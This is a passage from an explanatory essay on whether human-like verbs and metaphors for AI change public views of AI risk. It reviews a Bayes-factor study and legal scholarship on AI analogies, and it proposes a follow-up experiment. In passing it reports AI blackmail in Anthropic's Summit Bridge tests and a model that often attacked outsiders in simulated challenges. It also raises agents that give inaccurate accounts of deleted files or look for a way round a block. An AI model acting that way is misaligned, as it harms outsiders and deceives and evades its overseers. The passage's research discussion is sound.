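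The fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", consisted of excerpts about the dangers of AI, including one from Anthropic's report on the Summit Bridge blackmail tests. The researchers included this packet to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all. Without it, a finding of no effect might only have meant that the questions were not sensitive enough to detect a change.

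### What a Bayes factor is

An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads exactly 60 times in 100 tosses. That result is about 7.5 times as likely if the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads as if it is fair, so the Bayes factor is about 7.5 in favour of the biased coin.

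The study tested the hypothesis that the wording made no difference against the hypothesis that it made some difference, with small differences assumed to be more likely than large ones. Following a common convention, the researchers called a Bayes factor of less than 3 in either direction inconclusive, 3 to 10 moderate evidence, and above 10 strong evidence.

They compared the two wordings on 13 measures. These covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. When the data for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 measures. It was inconclusive for the remaining measure, which was about whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

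For language models alone, the evidence favoured no difference on seven measures and was inconclusive on the other six, including loss of control. The Bayes factor for loss of control was 1.94 in favour of no difference, which means the data were not quite twice as likely if the wording didn't matter as if it did. This figure depends on the effect size assumed under the alternative hypothesis. When the researchers halved that size, the factor dropped to 1.09, which is practically no evidence either way.

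For language models, the relevant figure for loss of control is 1.94. The combined figure, 7.14, looks much more decisive, but it also covers the packets on recommendation systems. The human-like wording went with slightly more worry about control in the packets on language models and slightly less in those on recommendation systems, so the two differences partly cancelled out.

### The packet that changed people's minds

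Reading about the dangers of AI did change some views. People came away with a less favourable opinion of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324) and less confidence in safety testing (36.87). The table shows how the average answer changed in each group, on five-point scales:

| Packet | Readers | Humans may lose control | Safety testing works | AI is good for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
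| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Everybody appeared to become less worried about losing control, even the people who had just read about blackmail, probably because the researchers asked different questions before and after. Beforehand, people said whether they agreed that humans may become overly reliant on AI for important decisions. Afterwards, they considered whether humans might be unable to turn it off, a much stronger claim. A test of whether the change in the group that read about dangers differed from zero was inconclusive.

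The questions changed in the same way for everyone, however, so comparing the groups with each other is more informative. Agreement fell least among people who had read about dangers, and it fell about twice as much after the packets on recommendation systems as after those on language models. This comparison uses the published averages and is not one of the researchers' own tests, but the difference between recommendation systems and language models is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A text's topic seems to have mattered far more than whether it used verbs that normally describe people.

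Hou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about content and style. They add that a small effect might build up over months of reading, or matter because AI news reaches so many people. Their participants were all Americans reading in a single session. The main packets on language models drew on articles from around 2024 that explained how the models work and what they can write or solve. Those articles were not about agents that delete files or attack strangers.

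A more basic limit is that the study varied wording and did not compare the parrot with the alien. Changing "thinks" to "processes" leaves readers free to picture the model however they like, whereas calling it a parrot gives them a picture that comes with predictions. The results are therefore fairly reassuring about verbs but don't show whether metaphors change views of risk. The packet on dangers did make a striking comparison, suggesting that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, but this appeared among pages of other material, so we can't tell whether it made any difference.

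### Fifty-five analogies for lawmakers

An effect too small to matter for most readers could still matter for a legislator or a judge. Courts often have to decide which existing rules apply to a new thing, partly by asking what it is like. If a court likens a chatbot to a product, its maker may be liable for defects, whereas if the court likens it to a speaker, the argument may depend on free speech.

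The legal scholar Matthijs Maas's 2023 review, "AI is Like...", lists 55 analogies for AI, among them the brain, the alien mind and the stochastic parrot. Maas writes that an analogy can influence policy by affecting which problems researchers study, which of those reach the political agenda, and later how courts interpret the law. He supports this with cases from the history of technology law, such as the arguments over whether "cyberspace" was a place.

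Such cases show that people used an analogy and that a policy followed. As with Microsoft's five-turn limit, the policy might have been the same without the analogy. A legislator who already wants strict rules may also look for a frightening comparison.

Researchers who analyse political speech often invent new categories of metaphor for each study, which makes the metaphors hard to count. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) proposes a shared set of 49 types. Stone developed it by sorting 685 metaphors from a linguistic database into themes and checking them against 82 earlier studies. One example is the AI "race", which draws attention to speed and away from safety. With common labels, researchers could track how often lawmakers talk about a race and whether such talk spreads before or after a vote. Even if it spread before, that wouldn't prove that the metaphor changed the vote.

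### Testing the parrot against the alien

An experiment on the comparisons themselves would not be hard to design. Every participant would read the same page about an agent that can search the web and edit a company's files, except for the opening sentence. In six versions, that sentence would liken the agent to autocomplete, a parrot, a talking left hemisphere, an alien mind, a library or a powerful insider. In a seventh, it would just call the agent a computer program.

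The crime studies suggest that researchers need to include the neutral version and to check, at the time of the experiment, how people understand each possible answer. They also suggest asking every question in the same words before and after. If researchers worry that the first round of questions will influence people, they could skip it for half the participants.

Researchers should ask participants what they expect the agent to do as well as how they feel about it. Participants could predict whether it will finish a week-long project, whether it will give an accurate explanation if it deletes a file, and whether it will look for another way in if the company blocks it. They could then choose the agent's permissions, including which folders it may open and which actions need a person's approval, because someone who calls an agent described as an alien frightening might still give it access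 to everything.

It would also help to test whether a comparison makes people more accurate, not just more worried. AISI's 100 simulated challenges provide some correct answers to check estimates against. Participants could read a short description of two models' earlier behaviour and estimate how often each one tried to attack outsiders, which Claude Mythos 5 did often and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. If the alien comparison raised both estimates and the autocomplete comparison lowered both, neither would have helped participants tell a dangerous model from a safer one.

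The experiment would need roughly 660 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect about the size of the one in the two-policy crime experiment (61.0% against 53.4%). The largest group in Hou's study had 191. Testing seven versions would take about 4,600 people. That would cost about $76,000 at the $16.50 that Hou and colleagues paid each participant, or less with a shorter text.

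Some participants should read a different article containing the same comparison every week for a few months, since a single reading doesn't closely match how people learn to think of AI as a parrot. Others could read the comparison with a sentence about where it fails, which is the version Barak and Lin would presumably want everyone to read.
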